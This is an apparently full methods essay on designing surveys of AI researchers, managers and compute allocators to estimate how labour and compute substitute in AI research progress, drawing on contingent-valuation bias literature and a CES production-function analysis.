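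The size of the imagined change affects how familiar it is to respondents and how much can be learned from their answers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Many managers have therefore seen their company double both its staff and its compute, but usually at around the same time. Part C is probably the easiest for them to judge, while parts A and B require them to separate the effects of two changes they experienced together.

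With equal weights on labour and compute, and constant returns to scale, changing labour alone would give these multipliers:

| Elasticity of substitution | A tenth of the labour | Half the labour | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 4.3 |

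The multipliers for a doubling are again similar across the cases, but for a tenfold increase the highest is more than twice the lowest. A halving is easy to imagine, especially for a team that has lost half its chips to another project, but it distinguishes the cases no better than a doubling. A surveyor who wants to know whether people can replace compute should therefore also ask about a tenfold increase, even though fewer respondents will have experienced anything like it.

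Answers in months are clearer than answers in percentages, because "50 per cent faster" can be read in two ways. Asking how long the same progress would have taken also has respondents compare equally difficult discoveries. If they were asked instead how much more progress the company would have made in twelve months, they would also have to consider whether the additional ideas were harder to find.

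A best guess with a range is better than broad answer bands, though bands are quicker to fill in. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire for its own staff, used bands of 20 percentage points for the share of work that had involved AI a year earlier. Bands like these are too wide for asking about the speed-up from doubling labour, because all the answers in the table would fall into a single band from 1.3 to 1.5. Several of Forethought's interviewees gave ranges without prompting, such as a speed-up of 2 to 10 times, and averaging the two ends would have hidden how unsure they were.

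### Asking what a team would give up

Managers could be asked how much compute their team would give up for one more researcher. This question is closer to the decisions they make than estimating progress is, and they can answer it without defining or measuring progress.

Suppose a team has 20 researchers and 2,000 chips, and its manager would give up at most 50 chips for another researcher of average ability. The team would gain 5 per cent more labour and lose 2.5 per cent of its compute. If the manager expects the two effects to cancel out, a one per cent change in labour must matter half as much as a one per cent change in compute. In general, for small changes,

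labour elasticity ÷ compute elasticity = compute given up per extra researcher ÷ current compute per researcher

Here the ratio is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. This gives only the relative size of the two elasticities, but part C can supply their absolute size. If doubling both inputs would multiply progress by 1.8, the elasticities add up to log 1.8 ÷ log 2, or 0.85. The labour elasticity is then 0.28 and the compute elasticity is 0.57. These imply multipliers of about 1.22 in part A and 1.48 in part B, provided the elasticities stay constant over a doubling. If the manager's direct answers to parts A and B are very different, the manager has probably misunderstood one of the questions.

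A second trade-off question could also show how easily people can replace compute. The manager would imagine that the team's compute had already doubled and again say how many chips it would give up for a researcher. If the first answer was 50, the second would depend on the elasticity of substitution:

| Elasticity of substitution | Chips given up now | Chips given up with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
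| 0.5 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.83 | 50 | 115 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 71 |

In theory, these answers separate the cases far better than part A does. When the inputs are complements, extra chips are of little use without more people, so the team would give up many more chips for a researcher. But the second question requires the manager to imagine one change on top of another. Asking the same team before and after a real increase in its compute would be more reliable.

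Bertolotti and colleagues used trade-offs to study scientists whose output is hard to measure. They analysed answers from 4,003 professors at large American research institutions, who considered four hypothetical offers covering five years:

- $250,000 more guaranteed research funding for a lower salary;
- $1 million more guaranteed research funding for a lower salary;
- no administrative duties for a lower salary;
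- 20 extra hours of duties a month for a higher salary.

For each offer, the professors gave the lowest salary they would accept. In a pilot, professors had found this easier than naming the salary that would leave them indifferent. The median professor would pay 10 cents for a dollar of research funding and $68 for one hour less of administrative work. The $68 is plausible because it is not far above the hourly wage of about $56 implied by the median salary of $140,000 and the median working week of 48 hours.

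Professors may consider research funding useful even if they would give up only ten cents of salary for a dollar of it, because they would bear the cost themselves while most of the benefit of their discoveries would go to other people. Measuring both funding and time in salary makes them comparable. Dividing the median salary professors would give up for an hour free of administration by the median they would give up for a dollar of research funding values the hour at about $680 of funding, although they would not spend every free hour on research.

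To turn the answers into beliefs about productivity, Bertolotti and colleagues assumed that

output = productivity × funding^γ × research time^(1 − γ)

A professor with a γ of 0.4 has an elasticity of 0.4 for funding and 0.6 for time. About 80 per cent of the γ estimates were between 0.2 and 0.6, so for most professors the funding elasticity was between a quarter and one and a half times the time elasticity. The average γ was highest in chemistry and engineering, which often need expensive equipment, and lowest in the social sciences. Professors with higher estimated productivity had also published more.

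These results suggest that people can give sensible answers to trade-off questions, but don't show whether money can replace researchers' time. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 and constant returns to scale. Funding pays for assistants as well as equipment, so γ can't be used as an elasticity for compute.

Trade-off questions are also more informative where a company sets each team's headcount and compute separately. Bertolotti and colleagues point out that someone who can buy as much of an input as they like at a fixed price will never offer more than that price. If a team could freely exchange its hiring budget for chips, its answer would just reflect what researchers and chips cost.

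A related argument is that a company's spending could be used instead of asking its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company minimises its costs, the elasticities are in the same proportion as its spending on each input. If it doesn't, its spending still reflects what it believes about them. But trade-off questions can reveal disagreements within the company that total spending would hide.

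The question should ask managers to trade one company resource for another, not to give up their own pay. The median respondent in METR's survey would sacrifice 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence. The answers varied enormously, and some exceeded the person's estimated pay. Also, most of the value of an employee's extra work goes to the employer. METR suggests asking employers how much they would have to be paid to go without AI tools, and taking the tools away from some respondents for a month so that the choice has real consequences.

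### Who can answer

Individual researchers know what slows down their own work, including how long they wait for chips. They also know their compute use better than its cost. Gelles and colleagues' survey of AI researchers got 332 answers about the hours of chip use in a project but only 261 about the cost, so questions about compute should be in chips or hours, not money. But researchers see little of other teams' work. They may also exaggerate the value of compute relative to people if they think their answers will affect budgets, because they would benefit from a larger allocation of chips, while new colleagues might compete with them for the existing ones.

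Research managers see several projects and often have to choose between requesting more people and more chips. METR recommends asking them, or staff who study productivity, because they are closer to being experts on what spending on AI tools achieves. Managers may benefit from a larger team and more compute, so they could overstate their answers to all three parts of the question. A trade-off question gives them less room to exaggerate because they have to give up one resource to get the other.

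The people who allocate compute are probably the best judges of part B, because they can compare requests from across the company and know what the next block of chips would go to. However, they rely on requests that teams wrote to win chips, and they may know little about hiring. Their interests could bias them in either direction. A long list of good projects without chips supports a bigger budget, but it could also suggest that they allocated the existing chips badly.

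A sensible survey would include all three groups and report their answers separately. If researchers value compute much more highly than the people who allocate it do, an average would hide that disagreement, which would be the most interesting result. Anthropic's staff questionnaire recorded each person's team, number of direct reports and balance between research and engineering, which allows some of these comparisons.

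The results also depend on who replies. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70 per cent of participants, $200 on average. People with a strong interest in AI tools may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported lower gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff gave more accurate answers because they knew of its earlier finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may be different.

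Bertolotti and colleagues had a response rate of only 3.3 per cent. They had planned for this by randomly varying the rewards and the number of reminders in their invitations, to test whether people who needed more persuasion gave different answers. They found little sign of this. A surveyor inside an AI company could avoid much of the problem by asking every research manager, though even a large company may not have enough of them for a precise estimate.

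### A model questionnaire

A few managers and compute allocators should try the questions before the full survey. Gelles and colleagues refined their questionnaire by interviewing AI researchers about its wording, then sent pilot versions to random samples of 500. The survey should also be short, since many of METR's participants complained of survey fatigue.

| Wording | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Think about your company's research over the past twelve months." | Respondents know what happened, and the company has records of its staff and compute. |
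| "By progress, we mean better methods that reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Do not count gains that come only from larger training runs." | Without this, a manager could count a bigger model as research progress in part B. |
| "Imagine that one thing was different at the start of the year and already in full use. The company otherwise knew only what it really knew then." | This excludes delays in hiring and installation, as well as a head start from earlier discoveries. |
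| "(A) It had twice as many researchers and research engineers, with the same mix of skills and seniority, and the same compute for experiments." | Respondents would otherwise have to guess how good the extra people were and whether engineers counted. |
| "(B) It had twice as much compute for experiments and the same staff." | Compute for experiments excludes final training runs and serving customers. |
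| "(C) It had twice as much of both." | The answer gives the returns to scale and a check on A and B. |
| "In every case, the company's largest model was the same size, each person had the same amount of AI help, and other companies made the same progress. Your company could change its research plans." | The first three conditions stop other inputs from changing as well. The last makes the answer about progress and not about repeating the same experiments. |
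| "How many months would the company have needed to make the progress it really made in twelve? Give your best guess and a range that you are 80 per cent sure contains the answer." | Months are less ambiguous than percentages. Dividing 12 by the answer gives the multiplier, and the range shows how unsure the respondent is. |
| "Answer part A again for ten times as many researchers and research engineers." | A doubling barely distinguishes substitutes from complements. |
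| "Choose a team you know well. How many researchers does it have? What is the largest share of its compute for experiments that it could give up for one more average researcher without slowing down?" | Multiplying the share by the number of researchers gives the ratio of the labour elasticity to the compute elasticity. For example, 5 per cent in a team of 20 gives a ratio of 1. |
| "Do you mainly do research, manage researchers or allocate compute?" | The surveyor can compare groups that see different parts of the company and have different interests. |

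## Known biases in hypothetical answers and ways to reduce them

Clear wording helps managers all answer the same question, but their answers can still be wrong, often in the same direction. Much of the evidence on such errors comes from economists who ask people what they would pay for things that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. Some of these economists also let people pay real money, then compared the hypothetical and actual payments.

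### Answers that cost nothing

After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, American officials needed a way to put a price on harm to wildlife that most people would never see. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) appointed a panel to decide whether surveys could do this. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* that a good survey was reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point, but that people tend to overstate what they would pay.

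One experiment they describe suggests how this happens. Its organisers asked some people whether they would donate money to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers, and gave others the chance to donate on the spot. More people said they would give than actually gave. But those who said yes named roughly the amounts that real donors paid, so the problem was mainly that saying yes was too easy.

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, covers 83 comparisons of stated and real payments from 28 studies. On average, people said they would pay 2.6 times what they really paid, but the median ratio was 1.35. A few extreme results, including a ratio of 25, account for most of the difference. An earlier meta-analysis by List and Gallet had a similar average. One of its main conclusions was that people exaggerate more about the compensation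 they would accept than about what they would pay, but Murphy and colleagues found that this depended on two extreme values.

*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered 131 studies. People in those studies said they would spend about twice what they really spent, according to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018). That is a fair summary of the average, but the gap in a typical study may well be much smaller.

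Murphy and colleagues also found that the bias grows with the stated amount. They estimate that people who say $10 would really pay about $10, while people who say $32.50 would pay about half that. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because an answer that happens to be too high raises both the stated amount and the ratio of stated to real payment. The same should hold for multipliers, so the highest answers in a survey of researchers deserve the most suspicion.

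A manager who imagines having twice the compute faces no consequences for being wrong, and can easily picture the experiments the team would run while forgetting the failed runs and the weeks spent getting new chips to work. Two signs of this are that people give higher speedup multipliers for imagined changes than for changes of a similar size that they have experienced, and that the highest multipliers come from the people who are least sure of their answers.

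### Why a multiplier is not a payment

These results apply only partly to research managers. Someone who says they would pay $50 for cleaner rivers is predicting their own behaviour, and can feel generous without spending anything. A manager who says that doubling compute would give 1.5 times the progress is judging a fact about the company, not promising money, and so lacks one important reason to exaggerate. The manager could also underestimate the gain, for example by failing to think of good uses for the extra chips.

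Dividing multipliers by the usual factor of two would therefore be a mistake. Halving a multiplier of 1.5 gives 0.75, which would mean extra compute slows research down. Halving only the gain gives a more sensible 1.25, but the valuation studies provide no evidence for that correction either. Even for payments, Arrow and colleagues thought no mechanical correction was possible, and Murphy and colleagues point out that economists have no theory of what causes the bias.

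Managers have the advantage of knowing their subject. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias* (2012) reports that adding these two factors explained the bias much better than the variables economists normally use. But familiarity may not be enough. Arrow and colleagues cite a reanalysis of a strawberry survey, which found that people overstated how many they would buy by as much as 50 per cent at some prices, though the original analysis had found no clear gap. Managers are also familiar only with changes they have seen, which rarely include a tenfold increase in staff with the same compute.

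The evidence on how people handle numbers and wording probably carries over better, because it doesn't depend on money. Arrow and colleagues also note that market researchers estimate relative demand more reliably than absolute demand, and this finding probably carries over better too. By analogy, managers may be better at comparing the benefits of extra staff and compute than at estimating the size of either, which is a reason to use the trade-off questions described earlier.

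### Twice as much, ten times as much

In 1991, researchers asked three groups of shoppers in and near Atlanta what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. They asked one group about saving 2,000 birds, another about 20,000 and the third about 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group (Carson, 1997, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*). The average was 10% higher for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, an elasticity of 0.02.

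Critics of such surveys think that people name the sum they would pay for the "warm glow" of doing good, whatever the size of the problem. Another possible reason is that both numbers of birds seemed small, because the questionnaire described 2,000 as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%".

Carson accepts that the bird survey found insensitivity to scale, but argues that better surveys can avoid it, and counts more than 30 other tests that used separate groups of respondents. He also reanalysed a smaller version of the bird study, in which 87 people thought aloud while answering. Without the two highest answers, the averages rose from $54 to $62 to $88 as the number of birds increased a hundredfold, which is still an elasticity of only 0.11. Nobody knows what the right elasticity would be, since people may reasonably care less about each additional bird.

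Researchers could read both "twice the staff" and "ten times the staff" as "a lot more staff". If the elasticity is constant, someone who expects 1.4 times the progress from twice the staff should expect about 3.1 times the progress from ten times the staff. If they say 1.6 instead, the implied elasticity drops from 0.49 to 0.20.

A forecaster could easily mistake this for evidence of a compute bottleneck, which would also make the tenfold answer low. Asking about part C at both sizes helps to distinguish the two, because a company with ten times as much compute can't be held back by a shortage of it. A respondent who gives 1.6 for twice as much of both inputs should give about 4.8 for ten times as much. If they say 2, they have probably ignored the size of the change, unless they can name something else that would be in short supply.

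Insensitivity also distorts comparisons between inputs when the imagined changes differ in size, as they did in the AI Impacts survey. Anyone who gave the same loss for the researcher and hardware questions would seem to believe that hardware's elasticity was half that of researchers.

### Examples and round numbers

People who have no number in mind may start from one in the question. In 2016, AI Impacts gave example answers with its questions. It told respondents to put the loss from halving the number of researchers at 50 if they thought progress was proportional to that number, and at 20 if they expected only 20 per cent less progress. The corresponding examples for hardware were 75 and 20.

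The median answers were 30 for researchers and 50 for hardware, close to 35 and 47.5, the midpoints between the examples given for each. Hardware may have seemed more important partly because one of its examples was higher. But respondents were not simply copying the examples, since the funding question gave only 20 as an example and the median answer was 40. AI Impacts gave everyone the same examples, so their effect cannot be measured.

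*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a 2023 survey that tested whether the format of a question changes the answers. Half the respondents received a set of probabilities and estimated when machines would have each probability of outperforming people at every task. The other half received a set of years and estimated the probability for each. The first group put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away. The years in the question may have anchored the second group's answers, though answering in probabilities could also have affected their estimates in other ways.

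Rounding causes a smaller but more predictable error. Suppose doubling the researchers would cut twelve months' work to 8.5 months. If a manager rounds this to 8, the implied labour elasticity is 0.58, and if they round it to 9, it is 0.42. With equal weights and constant returns, this gap is about as large as the one between strong substitutes and strong complements, for which the true answers would be 8.2 and 9.0 months. Answers that cluster at whole months, or at any value the question used as an example, are a sign of this error.

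### Forgetting what else the work waits for

When people imagine having more of one input, they tend to think about the work it would speed up and forget about the rest. Suppose a ten-week project has six weeks of human work and four weeks of waiting for runs to finish:

| Imagined change | Human work (weeks) | Waiting (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
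| Twice the staff | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Twice the compute | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Twice both | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ten times the staff | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.17 |
| Unlimited staff | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

These are the best possible results, because they assume people can divide the work perfectly and that twice the compute halves every wait. A manager who forgets the time spent waiting would say twice the staff means twice the speed, which implies an elasticity of 1 instead of 0.51. The error grows with the size of the change. With ten times the staff, the same manager would say the work goes ten times as fast, when it would go at most 2.17 times as fast.

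People make a similar mistake about coordination. Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012), in *The team scaling fallacy*, argue that managers focus on the gains from a larger team and neglect its costs. In their experiment, pairs took an average of 36 minutes to build a human figure from 50 Lego pieces, and teams of four took 52, according to *Small teams are quick & more productive* (2023), a short summary of the work. People consistently underestimated the extra time larger teams needed, and by more as the teams grew. Staats and colleagues accept that larger teams usually finish sooner, so the Lego result is best treated as evidence about people's forecasts, not about how many researchers a lab should hire.

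People also tend to overestimate the time saved by speeding up something that is already fast. Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson (2014), in *Modeling and debiasing resource saving judgments*, studied choices between investments in two production lines. In the paper's opening example, each line has to make 1,200 units, and the same investment would raise either line A from 30 to 40 units per hour of labour or line B from 70 to 110. The improvement to B looks larger, but it saves only about 6 hours, while the improvement to A saves 10. If AI tools have already made coding quick, managers may expect too much from making it quicker still.

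Bottleneck neglect shows up when someone's multiplier is higher than is possible given their own description of the project. Parts A to C can also reveal it. The situations in parts A and B average one and a half times as much of each input. If returns to scale are constant and extra resources bring diminishing gains, the multipliers for those two parts can't average more than 1.5. A manager who answers 1.8, 1.8 and 2 has probably thought about each input without remembering the other.

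### Wanting more chips, and wanting credit

Arrow and colleagues warn that an open-ended question about money invites strategic answers, because people can make a point by naming a large sum without having to pay it. They add that people who take the question seriously are more likely to notice this. They don't estimate the size of this effect, and it would be hard to measure in an AI company, where the teams that most want chips may also be the ones that would use them best.

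A high answer to part B suggests that a researcher has exaggerated to win more chips if the same researcher would give up plenty of compute for one more colleague. High answers from teams with pending requests for chips are weaker evidence of exaggeration, since those teams may really be short of compute.

Self-flattery can bias answers the other way. Researchers who are proud of last year's results may prefer to credit their own ideas rather than the computing power used to test them, which would raise their answer to part A and lower their answer to part B. Or they may overestimate what a team like theirs could do with more of anything. METR could check only two people's large reported gains against public results. Both people had overstated their gains, but two cases are too few to tell us much about how common this is.

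Self-flattery is easiest to see when respondents also assess other teams. If most groups say their own people matter more than the people on the average team doing similar work, some of them must be wrong. A company-wide average could hide the problem, because self-interest and self-flattery may cancel out in the answers about compute.

### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to warn people that respondents often overstate their answers, and to ask them not to. Economists call this "cheap talk". Crane reports that in Penn and Hu's 2018 analysis, it reduced the gap between stated and real spending by 41 per cent. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) found in 67 studies that it lowered stated values by about 20 per cent. The two results are consistent. If people say they would pay twice the real amount, a 20 per cent cut lowers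 their answer to 1.6 times the real amount, which removes 40 per cent of the excess.

A warning worked better where the bias was larger, but it could still make accurate people's answers too low. Arrow and colleagues wanted surveys to lean towards low values, which makes sense when a company might have to pay damages. Forecasters have no equally safe direction in which to err, because underestimating the labour elasticity could make them miss a rapid acceleration in AI progress. A surveyor should therefore warn about a specific mistake, such as forgetting the time spent waiting for runs, without suggesting that most answers are too high.

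Asking people how sure they are has done better in the tests. After a yes or no answer, the surveyor asks whether the respondent is "probably sure" or "definitely sure", or uses a ten-point scale, and then counts an unsure yes as a no. In the strictest version, described in the notes to *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, only a completely certain yes counts as a yes. Crane reports that asking about certainty reduced the gap by 99 per cent. Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson (2008), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements*, say that both the two-option question and the ten-point scale have removed the bias. Penn and Hu (2023) found that this remedy was more effective than a warning, but that it could also overcorrect.

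The certainty correction used in valuation studies, which counts an unsure yes as a no, would need some changes to work for multipliers. A surveyor could ask, "With twice the researchers, would the company have finished within nine months?" and vary the number of months at random. But counting every unsure yes as a no would push the estimate towards no effect. Valuation studies can use real payments to find how sure a person has to be before their yes should count. To set that threshold, a survey of researchers would need seed questions, whose true answers are already known. Without them, it is safer to report the confident and unsure answers separately.

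Telling people that their honest answers matter reduced the gap by 95 per cent in the same analysis. This could backfire inside a company, because managers who hear that the survey will influence next year's budget may take it more seriously but also have more reason to exaggerate. It would be better to promise that the answers won't affect any team's allocation, if that is true.

Yes-or-no trade-offs may reduce bias from self-interest. Arrow and colleagues preferred asking whether people would pay a stated amount, because this gives them no strategic reason to lie, and Murphy and colleagues found less bias in studies where people chose between options. A survey could ask managers whether their team would give up 50 chips for another researcher, and vary the number of chips between respondents. Each answer gives less information than an open-ended one, so the survey would need more people.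 Anonymity may reduce self-flattery. To test whether the interviewer's presence affected answers, Arrow and colleagues proposed that some respondents write theirs on a ballot and put it in a sealed box. A lab could run a similar test by letting a random half of its staff reply anonymously.

Breaking a project into steps directly targets bottleneck neglect. The closest test, by Svenson and colleagues, broke up an increase in speed rather than a project. People judged the savings from two successive increases, such as from 20 to 40 items per month of labour and then from 40 to 60, which showed them that the second increase saves less. Their later judgements improved significantly, but some bias remained.

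Breaking a project down into fixed weeks of work and waiting, as in the ten-week example, also implicitly assumes that labour and compute are complements. Adding up the weeks gives the same multipliers as the earlier formula for research effort with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In practice, extra staff might start another project during the wait or find an experiment that needs less compute. The surveyor should use the breakdown to remind people of the waiting, then ask how the team would change its plans, and only then ask for the multiplier.

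One check is to ask researchers about having half the staff as well as twice the staff. If extra staff bring diminishing gains, doubling them can't add more than twice what halving them would take away. Someone who thinks that half the staff would make 20 per cent less progress can't consistently expect more than 40 per cent extra from twice the staff. This check catches careless answers, but it can't show which of the two is wrong, and averaging them doesn't solve the problem.

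Asking the same person about several sizes of change is also disputed. Arrow and colleagues rejected this for environmental damage because people would adjust their answers to look consistent without making them more realistic. Carson thinks that comparing one person's answers is more informative than critics allow. A good compromise is to randomly split the sample in half, ask each half about a different size first, and then ask everyone about the other size. Comparing first answers between the halves shows whether people respond to scale, and comparing each person's two answers shows whether individuals are consistent.

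A survey can also give random halves of its sample different wordings, or the same question with and without a warning. Comparing the halves reveals a bias but doesn't remove it, and it requires a fairly large sample. If individual multipliers typically vary by 30 per cent around the average and each half has 50 people, a difference of less than about 12 per cent between the averages could easily be chance. An AI company may not have 100 research managers, so this method is best saved for large effects, such as the difference between a doubling and a tenfold increase.

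Finally, Arrow and colleagues recommend asking people to explain their answers. If a manager says that twice the staff would double the pace but never mentions compute, the explanation is more informative than the number, because it shows that the manager may not have considered whether the extra staff would have enough compute.

| Symptom in the answers | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
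| People give higher multipliers for imagined changes than for similar real ones, or the least certain people give the highest | Hypothetical bias | Ask how sure they are and report confident answers separately |
| Twice as much and ten times as much of both inputs get similar multipliers | Insensitivity to scale | State the numbers of people and chips, and give random halves different sizes first |
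| Answers cluster at example values | Anchoring | Remove the examples, or vary them at random |
| Answers cluster at whole months | Rounding | Ask for weeks and a range |
| Twice the staff doubles the pace, although the respondent reports long waits for runs | Bottleneck neglect | Ask where the time went and how plans would change, then repeat the question |
| The multipliers in parts A and B add up to more than 3, while part C is 2 or less | Bottleneck neglect | Show the respondent the conflict and ask for an explanation |
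| Doubling adds more than twice what halving takes away | A careless answer in one direction | Ask the respondent to reconsider both answers |
| Part B is high, but the team would give up a lot of compute for one more researcher | Self-interest, or a misunderstood question | Use yes-or-no trade-offs and keep the survey separate from budgets |
| Most teams say their own people matter more than those of similar teams | Self-flattery | Ask about other teams too, and let a random half reply anonymously |
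| Random halves give different answers to equivalent wordings | Sensitivity to wording | Report both results and treat the gap as part of the uncertainty |

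## Turning the answers into elasticities

A manager's answers to parts A to C give three multipliers: a for twice the researchers, b for twice the compute and c for twice both. The first two give rough elasticities for labour and compute, and the third gives the returns to scale. Comparing all three shows how easily people and compute can replace each other.

To put a number on that, a forecaster has to assume a formula for how the inputs combine. The usual choice is the constant-elasticity production function, a more general version of the earlier formula for research effort:

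R = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ)^(ν/ρ)

- R is the pace of research progress, as a multiple of the actual pace.
- L and C are research labour and experimental compute, as multiples of what the company really has.
- α is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − α for compute.
- ρ expresses how easily one input replaces the other, and gives the elasticity of substitution through σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It can't exceed 1, which would mean perfect substitutes.
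- ν expresses returns to scale, which are constant when ν = 1.

If both inputs double, the bracket becomes 2^ρ and the pace becomes 2^ν. Part C therefore gives the returns to scale directly:

ν = log2(c)

If only labour doubles, a = (α2^ρ + 1 − α)^(ν/ρ). Raising both sides to the power ρ/ν, and doing the same for compute, gives

a^(ρ/ν) = 1 + α(2^ρ − 1)

b^(ρ/ν) = 1 + (1 − α)(2^ρ − 1)

The weights cancel when these two lines are added:

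a^(ρ/ν) + b^(ρ/ν) = 1 + 2^ρ

Only ρ is now unknown. Algebra can't isolate it, but a spreadsheet can find it by trial and error. The equation always holds at ρ = 0, because any number to the power of zero is 1 and both sides equal 2. The forecaster should ignore this solution unless c is exactly a × b. Otherwise the spreadsheet could return σ = 1 for every manager. As long as a and b are both above 1 and below c, there is exactly one other solution.

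The weight on labour is then (a^(ρ/ν) − 1) ÷ (2^ρ − 1). Multiplying it by ν gives the labour elasticity at the company's present size, which can differ a little from the average elasticity over a doubling of labour.

Whitfill and Wu use the same function with different letters. Their exponent λ, which accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, corresponds to ν. Their model also has a parameter φ for how much existing algorithms help or hinder the search for better ones, but parts A to C provide no information about φ.

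### Comparing part C with the other two

To find out which side of 1 σ is on, it is enough to multiply a by b:

- If c is less than a × b, labour and compute are substitutes.
- If c equals a × b, σ is 1.
- If c is more than a × b, they are complements.

When σ is 1, the effects of the two inputs multiply. If people and compute are substitutes (σ above 1), a company gains less from doubling its chips when it has already doubled its staff, so c is less than the product of the two separate effects. If they are complements (σ below 1), the company gains more and c is greater than the product. The test works for any weights and any returns to scale.

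Mental shortcuts could also decide the result. A manager who expects 30 per cent more progress from part A and 50 per cent more from part B might add them and answer 80 per cent for part C. Adding percentage gains always gives less than multiplying the multipliers, so everyone who does this will seem to think the inputs are substitutes. Another manager might give the same first two answers and then assume that twice as much of everything means twice the progress. That manager's c of 2 is above 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95, which implies complements, even though the two managers may not disagree about research.

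A third shortcut is to add up the time a project takes. Suppose people's work takes a share α of the time, machines take the rest, and neither can start until the other has finished. With L times the labour and C times the compute, the project takes α/L + (1 − α)/C of its original time. Its pace is the inverse of that:

R = (αL^−1 + (1 − α)C^−1)^−1

This is the production function with ρ = −1 and ν = 1, so σ is 0.5 for any α, as in the earlier ten-week project. If many managers' answers give a σ of almost exactly 0.5, the managers have probably been adding up weeks, and the surveyor should ask whether their teams could rearrange the work.

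### What rounding does to the result

Take the manager who answers 1.3 for part A and 1.5 for part B. The table shows what different answers to part C would imply, including for a company with 900 times the labour and the same compute:

| Answer to part C | Returns to scale (ν) | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Multiplier for 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.77 | no valid value | – |
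| 1.8 | 0.85 | 6.6 | 121 |
| 1.9 | 0.93 | 1.3 | 41 |
| 1.95 | 0.96 | 1 | 13 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 5.3 |
| 2.2 | 1.14 | 0.52 | 1.9 |

With an answer of 1.7, the only nonzero solution is a ρ of about 1.7, which is above the maximum of 1. Even with perfect substitutes, c would be about 1.78 for this manager, so any lower answer contradicts the formula.

Hardly anyone can judge an imagined year of research to the nearest tenth. Most managers would consider 1.8 and 2.0 much the same answer, but 1.8 implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes and 2.0 implies that they are complements, so ordinary rounding can reverse the finding. The weight on labour is much more stable, staying between 0.37 and 0.41 throughout the table. Parts A and B can therefore give a usable estimate of how much people matter relative to compute even when part C is too rough to estimate σ.

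Answers in whole months are worse still, because they give this manager no way to say that labour and compute are substitutes. The manager's first two answers correspond to 9.2 and 8 months instead of 12, so the dividing line between complements and substitutes in part C is 9.2 × 8 ÷ 12, or about 6.1 months. An answer of 6 months implies complements, and 7 months has no valid solution. If the manager also rounds the 9.2 to 9, then 6 months gives a σ of exactly 1 and 7 months still has no solution.

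Asking for answers in weeks helps, but not enough, because a difference of one week can still change σ a lot. If the answers for parts A and B are 40 and 35 weeks instead of 52, an answer of 26 weeks for part C gives a σ of 0.77, 27 weeks gives 1.03 and 28 weeks gives 1.6.

When ρ is near zero, each one per cent error in the ratio of c to a × b moves it by about 0.09. If the ratio is typically off by 10 per cent, it would take about 80 managers to distinguish a ρ of −0.2 from zero with reasonable confidence. That assumes their errors are independent and as often too high as too low. If most of them forget the time spent waiting for experiments, surveying more managers won't correct that shared error.

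In Whitfill and Wu's model, once AI can replace human researchers and the stock of chips is fixed, progress becomes explosive only if φ exceeds a threshold that depends on σ. A φ of 1 means that each percentage improvement in algorithms is as hard to find as the last, and a lower φ means that improvements get harder. If labour and compute are complements (σ below 1), φ has to exceed 1. If σ is 1, φ plus the labour elasticity has to exceed 1. If labour and compute are substitutes (σ above 1), φ plus λ has to exceed 1. For the manager in the table, φ would therefore have to exceed 0.15 if the answer to part C is 1.8, 0.62 if it is 1.95, and 1 if it is 2.0.

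These thresholds are abrupt because the conditions describe labour growing without limit, but over any finite range the effect of σ is gradual. With equal weights and constant returns, 900 times the labour multiplies progress by 22 if σ is 0.95 and by 40 if it is 1.05. A forecaster who reported only "complements" or "substitutes" would exaggerate this already large difference.

### Forecasts that depend less on substitution

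The value of σ matters less when labour and compute both grow a lot. Kwa considers a company that gets eight times the compute in two years while AI makes each researcher 3.52 times as productive. With Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which assume a σ of 1, progress becomes 5.1 times as fast. If the same numbers are used as weights, progress would be 4.7 times as fast with a σ of 0.5 and 5.3 times as fast with a σ of 2. For a forecast like this, the returns to scale from part C matter more than σ.

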